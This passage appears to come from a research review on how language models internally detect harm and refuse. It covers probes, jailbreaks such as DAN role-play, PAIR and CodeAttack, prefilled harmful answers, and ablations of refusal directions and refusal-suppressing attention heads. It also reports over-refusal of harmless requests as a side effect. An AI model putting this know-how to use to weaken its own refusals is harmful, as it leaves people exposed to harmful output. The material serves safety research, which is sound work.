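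Zhang and colleagues' other results don't settle whether the model represented the harm while writing it. They tracked seven internal refusal-related features through one harmful answer from a Gemma model. The features were almost inactive during the harmful text and became active at the inserted header, which suggests that the tendency to refuse began there. The model could still have represented the harm through other features. The test also used only one prompt, and the features came from a tool trained on the base version of the model.

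The probe's accuracy may partly reflect writing style. All the harmful training answers came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave, while the harmless ones came from public collections. The prefills in their main test also came from a fine-tuned GPT model. But style can't be the whole explanation. When attackers used prompts to get Gemma-2-9b to write harmful answers itself, checking with the probe cut their success rate from over 50% to 2%, and the probe flagged only 0.4% of Gemma's answers to XSTest's harmless requests.

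Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *HARC* without inserting a header. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of answers and computed two directions, one separating harmful from harmless answers and one separating refusals from harmful answers. They computed similar directions at the end of the request, then compared three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round safety training). The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

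| Jailbreak | Harm signal after the request | Refusal signal after the request | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play (DAN) | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

With the role-play prompts, the model seems to have detected the harm without acting on it, since the harm signal was present from the start. With the reworded prompts, it seems to have detected the harm only after it began to answer. The explanation can therefore differ between attacks on the same model, although the contrast between these two was weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B.

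Chua and colleagues write that the refusal signal in the answer "comes too late", but they did not measure how late. For each kind of prompt, they used the token where the signal peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find but does not show when it began. Their harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, so the harm direction may partly represent subject matter.

### Recognising harm and refusing

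Each layer of these models has two parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes it at the current token. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, trained probes to read harm from each part. They measured refusal separately, by comparing how strongly the activations support words of refusal and words of compliance:

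refusal score = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

Here z_r and z_c are the model's scores for the refusing and complying words. The change in the refusal score across an attention block or an MLP is that part's push towards refusal. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average push on harmless requests from the average push on harmful ones, so that a general tendency to refuse would cancel out.

One study compared 18 base models with their trained versions. Probes could already detect harm in the base models, and training did not systematically improve detection. In all 18 pairs, however, training increased the MLPs' push towards refusal. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) also traces refusal signals to MLPs in late layers. Safety training appears to teach the model a response to harm that it could already largely recognise.

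Weng and colleagues could detect harm in the internal representations of six Qwen reasoning models at every point they sampled, though less clearly in the middle of the reasoning than at either end. The MLPs pushed only weakly towards refusal a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning. This push jumped to a median of 16.8 at the start of the answer, close to the 13.9 measured with reasoning switched off.

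A model with this pattern could register harm for hundreds of tokens before anything pushed it to refuse. But the score may exaggerate the contrast, because words such as "Sorry" usually come at the start of an answer, whereas a model that objects partway through its reasoning is more likely to write "but this could hurt someone". The jump also appeared under three other versions of the score in two of the models, so it doesn't depend on one word list.

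*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026), a small medical study, found a similar division by another method. It gave Gemma-3-27B a set of 20 unsafe clinical requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 harmless questions. A second model translated the activations at each token into a short description, and a judge labelled each description as neutral, concerned or refusing.

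| Requests | Concern while reading | Refusal while reading | Refusal while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 unsafe, refused | 11 | 5 | 14 |
| 6 unsafe, answered | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusal appeared during reading only for requests the model later refused, but the difference from the six it answered could be due to chance. Concern separated unsafe requests from harmless ones but did not predict refusal. The model refused 11 of the 17 unsafe requests that raised concern and all three that did not. These are too few cases to show that concern makes refusal less likely. The translating model may also add information of its own, as Hauke and colleagues acknowledge. If it correctly describes a request to fabricate data, a judge might read concern into the description.

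Both studies measured reactions to a harmful request. A model could handle its own harmful sentences differently, especially when the request looked innocent.

Two studies of DeepSeek's small reasoning models show that the point at which refusal appears to fail depends on the signal measured. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and read it at every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, its score rose, levelled off and then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Yang and colleagues tracked a refusal signal in some of the same models and found that it had already collapsed at the first token of the reasoning.

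The probes may have measured different things. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on refused harmful requests and ordinary conversations, so it could partly detect harm. Yang and colleagues used directions from parts of a related model that contribute to refusal. A model that represents harm throughout but has little tendency to refuse would score high on the first measure and low on the second, although this doesn't explain the late fall. The lags calculated from the two signals could differ by the whole length of the reasoning, so evaluators should report what they trained the probe to predict.

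### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe finds any pattern that helps it predict a label, whether or not the rest of the model relies on that pattern. Suppose that a model's activations contain a harm signal h and a separate signal g, and that its tendency to refuse is

refusal tendency = 0 × h + 5 × g

On plain requests, h and g rise together, so a probe on h predicts refusals very well. If a jailbreak lowers g but leaves h high, the probe still predicts a refusal, but the model complies. The probe's accuracy on plain requests would not have shown that h had no effect on refusal.

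Real models can come close to this arrangement. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) compared the harm direction in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages, with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. The cosine between the two never exceeded about 0.10 in any layer, on a scale where 1 means the directions match and 0 means they are at right angles.

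*SafeDepth* (2026) shows that a clear harm signal inside a model can fail to produce a refusal. A probe at layer 16 had an AUROC of 0.946, meaning that it scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. The researchers then changed whether the model ran or skipped one later layer. In six combinations of request and layer, this turned a refusal into a harmful answer. The change came after layer 16, so it could not have affected the probe's reading. These six cases don't show how often such failures happen in normal use.

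### What adding or removing a signal can establish

If removing the signal reduces refusals, the model was relying on it, at least in the cases where its behavior changed. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) removed a refusal direction from a model's activations, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. The remaining refusals presumably had some other cause. Removal can also damage the model more broadly, which makes any change harder to interpret. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, removing refusal directions worked less reliably in reasoning models than in others and noticeably reduced their general abilities.

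Researchers can test whether a signal can produce a behaviour by adding it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) added a refusal direction while models processed 100 harmless instructions, which made them refuse. When asked to describe the health benefits of yoga, one model generated a refusal stating that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction can evidently cause a refusal even when the request is harmless.

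*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tested which direction changes the model's judgement. According to the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong, they followed harmless instructions with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model normally answered "No". Adding a harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding a refusal direction generally left it at "No".

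The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the judgement, because a simple push towards refusing words would not produce it. The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because that direction promotes words like "No" and the answer could have stayed the same for that reason alone. In the discussion below the summary, the researchers agree that the refusal direction may elicit refusal words directly.

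#### Once or at every step

Kompella and Mahajan studied how a harm signal leads to refusal by first adding the harm direction once, at layer 10, and measuring how much this raised the probability of a refusal word, as read out at each later layer.

| Layer | Change in log-probability of a refusal word |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

The effect faded from layer to layer and disappeared before it reached the output. Because this happened within one computation, the experiment does not show how long a signal would last over successive tokens.

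They then added the direction at every token the model generated. This restored refusal for 65% of the harmful requests the model had complied with, versus about 13% for a random direction of the same strength. It caused the model to refuse only 4% of harmless requests.

Kompella and Mahajan conclude that refusal develops during generation. But their two tests measured different outcomes, one the probability of a word at a single position and the other refusal in a complete response. Repeated steering also changes the reasoning the model writes, which then becomes input. The first few steered tokens might have produced a cautious sentence that then led to the refusal, since text alone can trigger a repair. Researchers could separate the effect of steering from the effect of the text by steering the model while forcing it to write the words it wrote without steering.

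The model already represented the harm without the added signal, so adding it may have worked by strengthening a weak signal. Consistent with this, the harm direction was larger in English (37.4 on the paper's measure) than in the Indian languages (22 to 25). When a model recognizes harm but doesn't refuse, the signal may therefore be too weak or not connected to refusal.

#### Following the route to refusal

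Weng and colleagues took attention outputs from a harmful request and inserted them while the model processed a matching harmless one. In Gemma4-12B, this raised refusals of harmless requests from 14 to 58 out of 100. When they also restored certain later MLP outputs to their original values, refusals fell to 16, so most of the effect must have passed through those MLPs.

The route differs between models. In Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning, the same intervention left refusals at 29 out of 100. It also had little effect on the three models tested after they had finished reasoning, perhaps because the written reasoning had already determined the answer. Restoring randomly chosen later MLPs also blocked much of the effect, so the effect is not confined to a few layers.

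Some parts of a model can suppress refusal. Yin and colleagues found attention heads, individual units within attention, that lowered the refusal score. Disabling a small share of them reduced attack success to below 10% in poorly aligned models. In Sarvam-30B, halving the output of the last layer's attention restored refusal in 54% of cases and barely affected fluency. In models like these, developers might make repairs happen earlier by weakening the parts that suppress refusal, without improving detection.

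*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this after a model has begun to comply. The researchers set between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's parameters to zero, choosing ones that supported harmful answers and mattered little for harmless tasks. The altered models went back to refusing, even when the response was prefilled with the start of a harmful answer, and they could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Zeroing a random set of similar parameters did not have this effect.

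The altered models recovered better without better recognition, which is evidence that late recognition is not the only obstacle. But they also refused more harmless requests, so part of the gain may be general caution. Orgad and colleagues point out that their test shows the parameters are necessary for much of the harmful behaviour but does not show that they are sufficient to produce it.

### What can distort the lag

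The probe's threshold can determine which explanation the data seem to support. Suppose the score in the burglary answer reaches 0.3 at token 20, 0.6 at token 40 and 0.9 at token 80, and the repair comes at token 90. Thresholds of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 then give lags of 70, 50 and 10 tokens. A lag of 70 tokens suggests recognition without action, while a lag of 10 suggests late recognition, even though the model and the answer are the same.

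A probe that runs at every token also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 tokens is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. The first alarm will nearly always come too early, which makes the lag between detection and repair look longer than it is. Real errors cluster, so the true chance would be lower, but a threshold that works well on single tokens can still cause false alarms in a large share of answers.

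*Refusal-Gated Decoding* sets the thresholds of a refusal probe by choosing acceptable error rates. For example, the threshold for labeling a request a clear non-refusal can be set low enough that at most 0.5% of known refusals score below it. To measure repair lag, an evaluator could choose a threshold at which no more than 5% of complete harmless answers trigger a false alarm at any point, and also report the lag at a stricter and a looser threshold.

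A probe might also detect a request's topic instead of its harmfulness. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary conversations from another collection, so it might respond to mentions of weapons, drugs or locks even in harmless text. In Kompella and Mahajan's data, each harmful request has a similar harmless counterpart, which makes this mistake less likely.

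A harmful answer gives more evidence of harm as it gets longer. Twenty tokens into the burglary answer, a reader has seen a remark about back doors and the start of a list of tools. By token 80, the reader has most of the method. A signal that grows between these points may show only that there is more harm to detect. This could also explain Zhang and colleagues' finding that header activations separate better as answers get longer, which they interpret as growing awareness in the model.

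A text-only judge can provide a baseline for the probe by checking each sentence for the onset of harm. If the probe detects harm well after the judge does, the model was slow to represent something already evident in its text. If both detect it at about the same point, the probe may be picking up little more than what the text already shows. If the probe detects it well before the judge, that could mean the activations contain a plan for harm not yet written, though a better judge might have detected the harm sooner.

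The same internal harm signal can also precede different behaviour, because tokens are chosen partly at random. When token choice was made unusually random, the models in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* gave at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts for between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests they would otherwise refuse. Each model's activations at the end of a request were the same in all ten attempts. An evaluator who sees a strong harm signal and no repair should therefore sample several continuations from the same point before concluding that the signal did not affect the model's response.

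### A proposed experiment

An experiment that combines repair coding, probes and interventions could test all three explanations on the same answers. It needs an open-weight model and a few hundred harmful answers that the model wrote itself, some with repairs and some without. Coders would mark where the harm starts and where any repair starts. Each harmful request would have a harmless counterpart on the same subject, such as getting into one's own house after losing the key.

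The evaluator would train one probe for harm and another for refusal on separate subjects, using ordinary answer tokens and no inserted headers. They would set thresholds using the harmless twins. A text-only judge would mark where the harm becomes evident in each answer. For comparison, the evaluator would also take a probe reading at a header inserted in a copy of the answer. If the header probe detects harm where the ordinary-token probe finds none, the insertion has probably prompted a new judgement, though a weak probe could produce the same result.

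For the interventions, the evaluator would return to the start of each harmful passage and force the model to write the same next 40 tokens while changing its activations. The model would then write freely for 200 tokens, with no further interference. Because the forced words are identical, any difference in repair rates would have to come from the changed activations. The conditions would be:

- no change;
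- a harm signal raised to the level usually seen just before a repair;
- an added refusal direction;
- removal of the harm signal from the request and from any text before the passage;
- random directions of matching strength.

Another condition would replace the 40 harmful tokens with harmless ones from the twin answer and leave the activations unchanged. The evaluator would also run the additions on the harmless twins to check whether they make the model interrupt itself even when the answer is harmless.

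| Explanation | Timing that would favour it | Intervention result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Late recognition | The alarm comes long after the text-only judge's mark and just before the repair, at every reasonable threshold | Raising the harm signal at the start of the passage brings repairs forward |
| Recognition without action | The alarm comes before the passage or in its first few tokens, long before the repair | Raising the harm signal changes little, but adding the refusal direction brings repairs forward |
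| Reaction to the text | No alarm comes before the passage, and the score rises in step with the text-only judge's | Removing the earlier harm signal changes nothing, but replacing the harmful words ends the repairs |

If the alarm comes early and raising the harm signal still helps, the natural signal was probably too weak, as it may have been in Sarvam-30B. If removing the harm signal has no effect, the model may not use that signal, or it may hold the same information in another form. The evaluator could train a new probe after the removal to check whether information about harm is still readable.

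Coders should judge the complete continuation instead of its first few words, because Tian and colleagues found that text can end up harmful even after a strong initial push towards refusal. If repairs begin in 20% of continuations without an intervention and 35% with one, about 140 separate answers per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

The evaluator should also analyse each kind of jailbreak separately, because pooling them could average long and short lags into a figure that describes neither. If Chua and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B carry over to repairs, role-play prompts should produce long lags, with alarms before the answer begins, while reworded requests should produce later alarms and shorter lags.
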